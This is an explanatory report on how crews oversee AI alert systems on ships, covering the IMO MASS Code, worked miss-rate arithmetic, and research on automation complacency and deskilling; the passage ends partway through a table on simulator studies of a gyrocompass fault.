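# Human oversight and override for AI alerts on ships

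## What an AI alert system does on a ship and who must act on it

An AI alert system is software that interprets data from cameras, radar or other sensors on a ship and warns the crew of a danger. Shipowners use such systems mainly to detect other vessels, floating objects, fire, smoke, machinery faults and people who have fallen overboard. The warnings are advisory, so a person has to decide what each one means and act on it. The system is right most of the time, but it misses a small share of real events, usually without any sign that it has done so. How the crew copes with those misses may determine whether the automation makes the ship safer, so it matters where a miss can arise between sensor and officer, and who can catch it.

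### The path of an alert

A cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots in daylight. A wooden fishing boat lies 3 nautical miles ahead and 2 miles to the east, heading west at 8 knots. In fifteen minutes the ship will travel 3 miles and the boat 2, and they will be in the same place. The boat is a dangerous contact, meaning another vessel or object that will require the ship to act. It has no AIS transmitter (the radio device larger ships use to broadcast their identity and position), so the ship has to detect it by sight.

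The software starts with detection, searching each camera frame and radar sweep for anything that stands out from the sea. Wood reflects radar weakly, so in this case most of the evidence is a small patch of pixels near the horizon. The software then classifies the patch by comparing it with what it learned in training, and attaches a label and a score, for instance "fishing boat, 0.7". If the score falls below a cut-off, say 0.5, the software treats the patch as a wave crest or a glint of sun and drops it.

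The software then estimates the risk from each remaining contact, usually by calculating how close the two vessels will come if neither changes course or speed, and how long until then. If $r$ is the boat's position relative to the ship and $v$ is its velocity relative to the ship, the time to the closest point is $t = -(r \cdot v)/|v|^2$ and the distance at that point is $d = |r + vt|$. Here $r$ is (2, 3) miles and $v$ is (−8, −12) knots, so $t$ is a quarter of an hour and $d$ is zero.

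The system then compares these numbers with a threshold. Suppose it alerts when the closest distance is under half a mile and the time under 12 minutes. The alert comes three minutes after the first sighting, with the boat 2.9 miles off. A buzzer sounds on the bridge and a mark appears on a screen. The officer acknowledges the alert, normally by pressing a button to confirm receipt, then looks out of the window, finds the boat and turns the ship to starboard.

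Every figure in this example reflects a choice by a manufacturer, an owner or an officer, and the system can fail to alert the officer to the boat for several reasons. The camera may not resolve the boat, the classifier may score it at only 0.4, or the software may misjudge its course and predict a comfortable passing distance. The system may also detect the boat late. The two vessels close at about 14.4 knots, so if the software first detects the boat at 1.5 miles, the officer has just over six minutes left instead of twelve, although a log of alerts would show a success. Even when an alert comes in time, an officer may acknowledge it without looking up, so a button press is not proof that anyone looked for the boat.

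The other uses follow the same steps at different speeds. A machinery fault may take days to develop, which leaves time for a second opinion. A person in the water is a very small target and immediately falls behind the ship. For fire, some of the steps are already covered by the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in 2026 for ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. Under the Code, such a ship should have means to detect, confirm and locate a fire, and the means of confirmation should be independent of the means of detection. If nobody acknowledges the alarm, a secondary alarm should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. The Code is much less detailed on machinery, where it calls only for "measures"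 to detect malfunctions. Its search and rescue chapter deals with helping people in distress and has no provision for detecting that someone has gone overboard.

### Hits, misses and breakdowns

At any moment, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether a dangerous contact is present and whether the system alerts.

| | The system alerts | The system gives no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Hit | Miss |
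| **There is no real danger** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The officer on the bridge can see which column applies but not which row. This is a small problem after an alert, because the alert prompts the officer to look, and looking will usually distinguish a hit from a false alarm. When the system is silent, nothing prompts the officer to look. The bridge is quiet and the screen is empty whether the silence is correct or a miss, so the officer learns which it was only by finding the boat some other way. Lowering the cut-off or widening the threshold turns some misses into hits but also causes more false alarms.

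The system can also miss a boat without breaking down. When a camera loses power, the picture goes dark and the crew knows to search harder by eye. When the fishing boat in the example scores 0.4, the camera and software are both working, and the system correctly applies a rule that gives the wrong answer this time. IMO defines a failure as the loss of an item's ability "to perform the specified function". If the specification is to find 95 per cent of small boats, a system that misses one in twenty has not failed in that sense, and an engineer checking it for faults would find none.

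The Code's examples of additional alerts that a ship with autonomous functions should give have the same gap. They include equipment failure, entry into a fallback state (a predefined state for when the ship can no longer stay within its operating limits), and a critical system leaving its operational design domain (the range of conditions in which it is designed to work as intended). To raise any of these alerts, the equipment has to detect that something about its own condition or surroundings is wrong. It can detect dense fog if it measures visibility, but it has nothing to trigger an alert when the classifier mistakes a boat for a wave on a clear morning. This is a silent miss, which comes with no sign that the system is impaired. The crew is much more likely to spot a missed boat after a warning about a salt-covered lens, because the warning has already prompted someone to look out of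 the window.

### Who has to act

The master commands the ship and is responsible for its safety at all times, even when asleep or in a cabin. The officer of the watch is in charge of the bridge at a given time and acts for the master, deciding whether a contact is dangerous and giving the order to turn. "Lookout" means both the duty of watching by sight, hearing and all other available means, and the person assigned to it, who reports to the officer of the watch.

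The officer of the watch is responsible for acting on an alert about a fishing boat. The engineer on duty is responsible for a machinery alert, and a fire or a person overboard soon involves most of the crew. IMO applies the same principle to ships under its new code, which should present an alert for handling only where the person in charge of that task is working. Other stations may show the alert for information, and the master should receive alerts at all times. The operator of such a ship may work ashore in a remote operations centre, and the master may work there too, but only if nobody is on board.

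For conventional ships, two treaties set these duties. The 1972 collision regulations (COLREG) set out how vessels must keep a lookout and give way to each other. The 1978 STCW Convention governs how seafarers are trained and certified and how they keep a watch. Both place the lookout duty on the ship and its people. An AI alert system can serve as one more available means of keeping a lookout, but installing one doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to look and listen. In the example, the ship must give way to a boat crossing from its starboard side whether or not the software has detected the boat.

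### The MASS Code and its timetable

IMO defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code for such ships at its 111th session in May 2026, and the Code has been in effect on a non-binding basis since 1 July 2026. The Code supplements the older treaties, so a MASS must still comply with COLREG and with SOLAS, the main convention on ship construction and equipment.

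The Code covers cargo ships to which the first chapter of SOLAS applies, and any remote operations centres that serve them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) describes these in practice as cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO also invites governments to apply the Code to smaller MASS as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships. A further condition, important for AI alert systems, is that the Code applies when the Administration (the government of the ship's flag state) considers compliance with other applicable instruments "impracticable or insufficient".

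IMO (2026) expects to develop a binding version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called this timeline unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept 2030 as its target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit the date.

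In the meantime, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. In May, the working group ran out of time to draft a framework for this phase and left it to the committee's next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026).

### Does an AI lookout that only advises fall under the Code?

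A ship under the Code should have a MASS Safety Certificate, a risk assessment, a documented operational design domain for each autonomous function, and logged data that the ship or company keeps for at least 30 days. These provisions don't apply to a conventional ship with the same cameras and software.

The preamble seems to settle the matter. A ship qualifies as a MASS if it uses autonomous or remotely operated technology "augmenting or replacing" functions that the onboard crew would otherwise perform. IMO states that "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS".

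The Code's definitions, however, support the opposite conclusion. Equipment is autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to "determine control action(s) without human intervention" under specified conditions. A control action is "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions". Read literally, the "or" means that any one of the four is enough. An AI lookout acquires and analyses images without human help, so it would be autonomous. It also augments the work of the human lookout, so the ship would be a MASS. The Code even lists situational awareness as a navigation function that can be autonomous by itself, and it applies to individual autonomous functions when a crew on board handles all the others. Supervision by an officer would not change this, because every autonomous function is expected to have human oversight under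 the Code. Working from a late draft, Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in that expectation and doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

The drafting history explains how the problem arose but doesn't resolve it. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members set and check technical standards for ships, proposed a different definition in its *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024). It defined a control action as acquisition, analysis, decision-making *and* implementation taken together. An advisory lookout would not have met this definition, because it never implements anything. IMO kept the "or". This did little harm in the February 2026 draft in Spain, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom and IACS's *Comments for consideration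 in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), which defined "autonomous" as "controlled by automation without human assistance" and didn't use the term "control action" there. The adopted text joined the two definitions. It is hard to tell from the documents whether anyone intended the result for advisory systems.

Commentators also disagree about how to classify a crewed ship with decision-support tools. Crossley (2026), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, writing for the ship insurer West, treats such a ship as conventional and asks whether the automation reduces, replaces or relocates human control. That test is sensible, although the advice predates the Code's adoption and concerns how owners should fill in declaration forms. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, reports instead that the Code covers four degrees of autonomy, the lowest of which is a crewed ship with automated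 decision support. This reading is weaker because the four degrees come from an earlier IMO exercise on how existing treaties would apply to autonomous ships, and they do not appear among the adopted definitions.

The Code probably does not cover a ship whose AI lookout only advises and whose bridge keeps its full human watch. Read literally, the Code would also make a MASS of any ship with an ordinary radar set, since these have long tracked contacts and calculated closest distances automatically. The preamble's sentence on enhanced automation would then exclude almost nothing. The condition about other instruments also supports the narrower reading, because a ship that keeps a proper human lookout can comply with COLREG and STCW as they stand, and its flag state has little reason to find them insufficient.

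Whether the Code should apply depends on how the system is used, even if the software stays the same. If the owner relies on the AI to take the human lookout off the bridge, or connects its output to the steering, the case for applying the Code is strong because the technology is replacing a crew function. The case is harder to judge when a ship formally keeps a lookout but the officer of the watch has come to depend on the alerts, because the definitions don't cover that gradual change. An owner can at least put the intended use in writing and get the flag state's view before installation. The owner can also voluntarily adopt the Code's documented operational design domain and data logging, which are useful on conventional ships too.

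## How much a small share of missed events adds to the risk

When an AI alert system misses a fishing boat, the ship is in danger only if the officer of the watch misses the boat too. Working out the risk therefore requires both the system's miss rate and an estimate of how often the officer misses the same contacts.

### The share of contacts that nobody catches

Let $m$ be the share of dangerous contacts for which the system gives no alert, counting an alert that comes too late to act on as no alert. Let $q$ be the officer's miss rate for these contacts, when the system is silent. Let $r$ be the officer's miss rate after an alert, for instance through acknowledging it without looking up. The share of dangerous contacts that nobody catches is then

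$$mq + (1-m)r$$

Without the system, the officer would miss a share $h$. The system makes the ship safer if the expression above is smaller than $h$.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the same formula to radiologists who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. They also rearranged it, in effect, as $r + m(q - r)$. Improving the software cannot bring the result below $r$, and each extra miss by the system adds $q - r$ to the expected number of missed contacts.

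Suppose, for illustration, that a ship meets 1,000 dangerous contacts, with $h$ = 2%, $m$ = 5% and $r$ = 0.1%. Without the system, the officer misses 20 contacts. The system misses 50 and gives an alert for the other 950. If the officer still searches as carefully as before, so that $q$ is also 2%, the officer misses one of the 50 and about one of the 950, or about 2 in total. If the officer has come to rely on the alerts and misses half of the 50, the total rises to about 26, which is more than the officer would miss without the system, even though the software performs the same in both cases.

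The break-even point is where the two sides are equal:

$$q = \frac{h - (1-m)r}{m} = \frac{0.02 - 0.00095}{0.05} \approx 38\%$$

The system helps as long as the officer finds more than about 62% of the contacts it misses. Even an officer who used to find 98% of all contacts may fall short of that, because officers tend to check less when a system is usually right.

The miss rate after an alert, $r$, matters even when it is small because it applies to 950 contacts. If frequent false alarms led officers to dismiss real alerts and raised $r$ to 1%, officers would miss nine or ten alerted contacts instead of one. The break-even value of $q$ would fall to 21%.

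### When the handling of misses decides the outcome

The same arithmetic can test the claim that the handling of rare failures decides whether automation is safe. Take the worst case, an officer who has stopped looking and only responds to alerts, so that $q$ is 100%. The system still helps if

$$m < \frac{h-r}{1-r} \approx 1.9\%$$

With a system that misses 1% of dangerous contacts, this officer misses about 11 in 1,000, compared with 20 unaided. At this miss rate, contrary to the claim, the system helps however badly the crew handles the absence of an alert. The crew's handling still affects how much it helps, since a vigilant officer with the same system would miss only about one in 1,000. If the system misses more than 1.9% of dangerous contacts, handling determines whether it helps or harms.

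The threshold depends mainly on how good the unaided watch is, so the same miss rate can be harmless for one task and worrying for another. Zoe, a camera system that detects people falling overboard, found 97% of simulated falls during a 90-day trial on a cruise ship, according to Marine Industry News' *AI-powered MOB system gains Lloyd’s Register certification after 90-day trial*. Without such a system, it can take hours before anyone on a cruise ship raises the alarm. If a crew would fail to notice half of all falls in time, a system that misses fewer than about half will help, even if nobody watches the ship's side any more. For a lookout system, the same 3% miss rate would be above the 1.9% threshold, because the officer in the example already finds 98% of contacts.

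The 3% figure may not apply in rough weather. Zoe is certified to ISO 21195, under which testers use a manikin in waves of up to 2.5 metres, without rain or snow. Performance may be worse outside those conditions, and ISO (2020) states that nobody can currently quantify by how much. Zelim, the manufacturer, says the trial included difficult winter weather, but the single published figure does not separate rough days from calm ones. For this task, the conclusion would probably hold even with a much higher miss rate.

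### Contacts that defeat both camera and eye

Setting $q$ equal to $h$ for a vigilant officer assumes that the 50 contacts the system misses are no harder to see than the rest. They are likely to be harder, because the conditions linked to missed detections also hide boats from an officer at the window. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of detection methods, links missed detections to fog, low light, rain and reflections, above all for small, distant targets that barely stand out from the background.

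Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes the general problem that components meant to back each other up fail together more often than their average failure rates suggest when the chance of failure varies with operating conditions. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 contacts appear in clear daylight and 100 in fog or darkness. The system misses 2% of contacts in clear daylight and 32% in fog or darkness, while the unaided officer misses 1% and 11%. The averages are still 5% and 2%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the system and the officer both miss the same contact about 3.7 times, whereas multiplying the averages gives only one such miss.

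The overlap may be greater still. Suppose an unaided officer misses 20%, or 10, of the 50 contacts that the system misses. The officer's other 10 misses are among the 950 contacts that the system detects, so $h$ is still 2%. If the officer stays just as vigilant when using the system, about 11 contacts are missed in total, compared with 2 in the earlier calculation. The system therefore prevents 9 misses instead of 18.

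The break-even value of $q$ is still 38%, but the officer's miss rate on these contacts now starts at 20%, so it only has to roughly double to cancel the benefit. Under independence, it had to rise nineteenfold.

In breast screening, people tend to miss the same cancers that software misses, and they may miss more of them when they see the software's output. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) measured both effects. Working without the software, 19 readers missed 10% of the cancers it had marked correctly and 54% of those it had left unmarked. They never saw the marks, so the difference reflects how hard the cases were. Another 20 readers, who saw the software's output, missed 79% of the unmarked cancers. The study did not assign readers to the groups at random, and six of the 30 cancers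 were probably invisible on film. Excluding those six, readers missed 46% of the unmarked cancers without the software and 67% with it.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested the same radiologists with and without AI results, which avoided the problem of comparing different readers. The radiologists missed between 20.7% and 33.0% of the cancers that a simulated AI called normal, depending on how the researchers presented its results, compared with 2.7% of the same cancers when they worked unaided. This was a pilot with five radiologists and only four such cancers. An explicit "normal" is also a stronger cue than the absence of an alert on a ship's bridge.

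In these two studies, the miss rate was roughly 18 to 30 percentage points higher when people saw the wrong output. The same rise would take an officer's miss rate from 2% to between 20% and 32%, which is below break-even, or from 20% to between 38% and 50%, which is at or above it. Reading X-rays is very different from keeping a watch, so this is not a forecast for ships, but it suggests that the independence assumption can change the answer.

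An owner can reduce the overlap by choosing sensors that fail in different conditions from the human eye. *Electronic Outlook* (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports that a thermal camera showed objects equally well by day and night in ferry trials for the Danish Maritime Authority. Such a camera could find an unlit boat that the officer has little chance of seeing.

Improving the software can prevent more misses on difficult cases than on easy ones. In a numerical example by Strigini and colleagues, difficult cases make up a tenth of the total, and reader and software together miss 18.9% of all cases. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on easy cases lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cases anyway. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. A buyer should therefore ask how a system performs on difficult cases, such as small, unlit boats,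 before relying on a better average.

### Methods for dependent failures

The most direct method, which Strigini and colleagues recommend, is to divide the cases into classes of similar difficulty, apply the formula to each class, and weight the results by how common each class is. For a ship, the classes might combine visibility, light and size of vessel. The weights should come from the ship's own route, since a trial in a sunny strait provides little information about winter fishing grounds.

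If the data are too sparse for this, an analyst can at least test different degrees of dependence. THERP, a method from the nuclear industry for estimating human error, has five levels of dependence. Applied here, its equations amount to $q = h + d(1-h)$, where $d$ is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. With the original inputs, they give the following results.

| Dependence | $q$ | Contacts missed per 1,000 |
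|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2% | 2 |
| Low | 7% | 4 |
| Moderate | 16% | 9 |
| High | 51% | 26 |
| Complete | 100% | 51 |

The break-even point is between moderate and high dependence. The table shows how sensitive the result is to dependence, but an owner can't use it to work out which row applies. THERP's equations describe how one human action affects the next, so applying them to software and an officer is questionable. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, also question the basis for the values of $d$.

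Collision researchers can use a more flexible tool called a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities influence others. *Causation Probability Modelling*, published by IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation, recommends Bayesian networks over fault trees, which combine separate causes of an accident but handle dependence between them poorly. In IALA's network for two ships on a collision course, both crews try to detect each other in the same visibility. An analyst could extend this network so that visibility, darkness and the size of the other vessel influence both the AI alert system and the officer.

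Such models have been used before to help decide how many people a watch needs. The Danish maritime administration commissioned *Risk Analysis of Conventional and Solo Watch Keeping* (1998) to help evaluate trials in which the officer of the watch was the only lookout during darkness. IALA's network also covers ships equipped for a sole lookout.

### Weighting misses by severity

Some missed contacts are much worse than others, though this section has so far counted them all the same. *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?* (2018) discusses an image in which the software's outline of a large vessel leads it to miss a kayak much closer to the camera. The kayak has no radio transmitter and barely shows on radar or sonar. A score that counts detected objects would record one hit and one miss, although no other sensor is likely to catch the kayak.

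Multiplying the expected number of misses in each class by the harm a miss would cause accounts for severity. Suppose the 50 contacts that the system misses are small boats whose crews would probably not survive a collision, so each has a weight of 10, while the other 950 each have a weight of 1. The officer alone misses 10 of each kind, for a total harm of 110. If the officer stays just as vigilant with the system, the total is about 101. The system then reduces missed contacts by almost half but expected harm by only 8%.

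The break-even point also drops, from 38% to about 22%. The officer starts at 20% on these boats, so even a slight loss of vigilance would make the system harmful overall.

Systems that miss less than 1.9% of contacts are also less reassuring when severity is taken into account. Suppose a system misses only 10 contacts in 1,000, all of them small boats with a weight of 10, and an unaided officer would miss two of these and 18 others with a weight of 1. The harm is 38 without the system and about 101 with the system and an officer who has stopped looking, even though missed contacts fall from 20 to 11.

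The weighting can also make the system look safer. If the 50 contacts in the main example were mostly driftwood, with a weight of 0.1, the harm would fall from 11 to about 6 even if the officer never looked. The weights are judgements, so an owner should write them down before seeing the results.

### What published maritime figures can supply

Published studies of ships report figures related to these rates, but don't measure the rates directly. In the test images used by Blanke and colleagues, the software found every nearby ship and buoy but only about 66% of distant ships and 33% of distant buoys. For ships, $m$ should be the share still undetected when the officer has to act. The 34% of distant ships missed in these images is a different measure, because an approaching vessel appears in many images and becomes easier to detect as it gets closer.

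The same trials compared the software with navigators who wore eye-tracking glasses. On average, the software classified an object 24 seconds before the navigator's eyes settled on it, but the difference varied widely and the navigator was sometimes first. The glasses worked only in daylight and could not show which radar contacts the navigator had noticed, so the trials do not provide a value for $h$ either.

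Maritime Reporter (2021) gives the ranges at which a zoom camera and a human lookout can detect a boat 4.7 metres long. The camera can detect it at 3.8 km. A person can detect it at 1.7 km when looking almost straight at it, but at only 0.1 km when it is 30 degrees off to the side. At the 14.4-knot closing speed of the fishing boat described earlier, the camera's range leaves about eight and a half minutes. The lookout's range leaves just under four minutes when looking almost straight at the boat, and about 14 seconds when it is off to the side. The unaided miss rate for small boats must therefore depend heavily on how often the lookout scans each part of the horizon.

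IALA gives a much smaller number, a causation probability of about 9 in 100,000, which is roughly the chance that ships on a collision course fail to avoid each other. Its model produced 9.0 per 100,000, and observed accidents gave 8.4. This is consistent with an $h$ of 2%, because a contact that one officer misses will usually end without a collision, often because the other vessel turns. The causation probability is therefore not a suitable substitute for $h$ in the formula.

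The least certain input may be how often the unaided officer misses dangerous contacts. The engineering company ABB notes that automation at sea generally has to be at least as safe as the manual system it replaces, yet definitions of human lookout performance are vague, and performance varies with the person, alertness, time of day and weather. With $m$ at 5% and $r$ at 0.1%, the break-even $q$ is 18% if the unaided officer misses 1% of dangerous contacts, and 98% if the officer misses 5%. An owner who has measured only the software cannot tell which break-even applies, so trials need to include the crew working without the system as well as with it.

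## Why officers check less when a system is usually right

In the worked example, the AI alert system stops making the ship safer once the officer of the watch misses more than about 38% of the contacts that the system misses. Officers can miss that many because people often check a system too little when it is usually right, a tendency researchers call automation complacency.

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial process control. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Experiments on vigilance had already shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this monitoring. But then someone has to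 notice when the alarm isn't working, and operators don't check it effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An AI lookout is an alarm of this kind. When it misses a boat, the officer may be busy with something else and not look, may look but not see the boat, or may see it but misjudge it for lack of practice. These failures take anywhere from minutes to years to develop, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others.

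### Attention moves to other tasks

Most later work builds on an experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant in some cases, at either a high or a low level, and in others alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

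After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its misses than people whose routine varied in reliability. A later review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), gives the detection rates as 33% and 82%. When people only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected them very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So they could see the malfunctions, but missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

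The result has held up reasonably well. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, both experts and novices show the effect, and simple practice does not remove it. In *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the automated task from the edge of the screen to the centre, and people still monitored it poorly. This suggests that mounting the AI display directly in front of the officer probably would not solve the problem.

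A weakness of the 1993 experiment is that even its more reliable routine missed about one malfunction in eight, so people had many chances to learn that it was fallible. But an officer may see an AI lookout fail only once in several weeks. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to that situation because its automation failed only once. People were less likely to catch the failure when it came late in the session.

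On a bridge, the competing tasks are paperwork, radio calls, chart work and other ships. A modest shift of attention towards them can be enough to cancel the benefit of the system. Suppose the wooden fishing boat becomes visible to the naked eye 12 minutes before a collision, and the ship needs 4 minutes to turn clear. The officer then has a window of 8 minutes in which to see it. If the officer looks carefully around the horizon every $T$ minutes, where $T$ is longer than 8, the chance that no look falls inside the window is

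$$1 - \frac{8}{T}$$

This reaches 38% when $T$ is about 13 minutes. An officer who goes from looking every 8 minutes to every 13 loses the whole benefit, perhaps without noticing the change. Both intervals are far too long for the proper lookout that COLREG requires at all times. The window is much shorter for small boats. A person can see the 4.7-metre boat mentioned earlier less than four minutes ahead, so a ship that needs four minutes to turn clear has no window.

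### Rare targets are harder to find

The calculation assumes that an officer who looks in the right direction always sees the boat. Research on visual search suggests that people can miss what they are looking for, especially when they rarely find anything.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among images of overlapping objects, in a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Volunteers who rarely found anything became quicker to answer that there was no tool, and often gave up before they would normally have found one.

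Some of these misses may have happened because people pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, repeated the test with more realistic luggage images and found that people still often missed some types of rare targets.

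The effect also appears in professional work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a screening practice, where fewer than one case in a hundred has cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

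An AI alert system leaves even fewer targets for the officer to find unaided. Suppose a ship meets one dangerous contact every ten hours and the officer looks around every 8 minutes. Without the system, about one look in 75 could find a dangerous contact, which is already close to the lowest rate in Wolfe's experiment. If the system alerts the officer to 95% of these contacts, only about one in 1,500 looks made without an alert could find one. The experiments did not test rates that low, so we cannot get the miss rate from them. If each look had an 80% chance of finding the boat, the break-even interval in the earlier example would fall from 13 minutes to about 10.

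Unlike a baggage screener, an officer keeping lookout may get several chances to see a target, because an approaching boat gets closer. How much the extra chances help depends on whether the officer searches again properly or only glances at the same piece of sea and concludes that it is empty. An alert, unlike silence, makes a real target likely, so the officer has good reason to keep searching, at least until false alarms have made alerts less believable.

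Frequent looking therefore does not prove that an officer is checking effectively. An officer who looks out every few minutes but has found nothing for a month may be attentive by ordinary standards and still miss a boat in plain view.

### Skill fades without practice

Attention can return in seconds when something prompts it, but lost skill takes much longer to recover. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automated process may have become an inexperienced one. When experienced process operators changed a setting by hand, they made few adjustments and the process moved smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshot and corrected repeatedly, and had trouble telling whether an odd response came from a fault or from their own handling. An operator usually has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more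 than average skill.

Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Early automated plants could rely on operators who had run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. The same may happen on ships. Cadets now joining may not learn to judge a crossing vessel by eye before they use an AI lookout, as today's masters did.

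Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a simulator study of 16 airline pilots. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning had stayed fairly good, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. For an officer of the watch, steering by hand may therefore be less of a concern than working out how a distant vessel is moving from its lights.

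*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Like an AI lookout, the software finds things for a person who is also looking. In examinations carried out without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also covered only a few months, which may be too short for skill to fade, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point something out.

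On ships, the evidence for loss of skill is mostly testimony. In *Smarter Ships*, Morgan (2026), a former marine engineer, describes how junior engineers once learned to recognise a failing pump by its vibration or overheating insulation by its smell. Alarms then replaced continuous watchkeeping in the engine room. Morgan argues that engineers now mostly react to alerts, and that slow or unusual faults outside the alarm limits can go undetected until it is too late. This is plausible, but Morgan gives no data on how many faults engineers found before and after the change.

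Loss of skill can also make the system look more useful than it is. If an owner measures $h$, the unaided officer's miss rate, after two years of using the system, the officers may have become worse at unaided watchkeeping. The owner would then be comparing the system with a less capable watch than the ship had before installation. Measuring $h$ before installation avoids this.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

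Besides alerting officers, a system can recommend a turn or carry one out. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to study the effects of giving a system more of the work. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people with more of it tended to perform worse and understood the situation less well. These problems were most likely to appear once a system moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

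Researchers sometimes call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. If it holds at sea, an AI lookout that only marks a boat on a screen should leave the officer better prepared for a failure than one that also recommends a course. But systems that only detect things can still do harm, as in the breast-screening studies, where the software that misled readers only marked or classified images.

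Much of the evidence for this general pattern comes from simplified laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) dispute the pattern in their paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They did not find the expected trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator, and they question whether designers of complex systems should rely on it. Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation). They argued that the lumberjack effect concerns what people do after automation fails, and that the nuclear experiment had not properly tested this.

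Laboratory tasks with volunteers can exaggerate the effect, because trained operators can rely on procedures, colleagues and years of knowledge. But an experiment that doesn't include a suitable failure can't show that failures are harmless. A useful test for ships would compare how qualified officers respond to the same boat, missed by the system, when the system only gives alerts and when it recommends manoeuvres. Until someone runs that test, shipowners have reason to be more cautious about recommendations than about alerts, but no reliable figure for how much more cautious to be.

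### How many officers noticed a compass fault

The most direct maritime evidence comes from two simulator studies at Newcastle University. They tested a conventional autopilot rather than an AI lookout, but the main displays looked normal during the fault, as they would in a silent miss.

An autopilot steers by a gyrocompass, which also supplies the heading on the bridge displays. In both studies, the gyrocompass began to drift. The autopilot turned the ship to keep the displayed heading constant, so the ship left its course while the display still showed the intended heading. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects. Participants could find the fault by checking a second gyrocompass, the magnetic compass or the movement of other vessels. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground in 1995 after its crew failed to make a comparable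 check on its position.

In the first study, *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Chan, 2024), 50 seafarers and cadets each completed three 20-minute exercises and also had routine paperwork to fill in. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) followed with a 30-minute exercise for 60 people, half qualified officers and half cadets with at least 12 months at sea. The drift was slower this time, and participants had longer to notice it. If they did not, an alarm eventually warned them that the ship was too far off its track.

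| Gyrocompass fault | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 60 |
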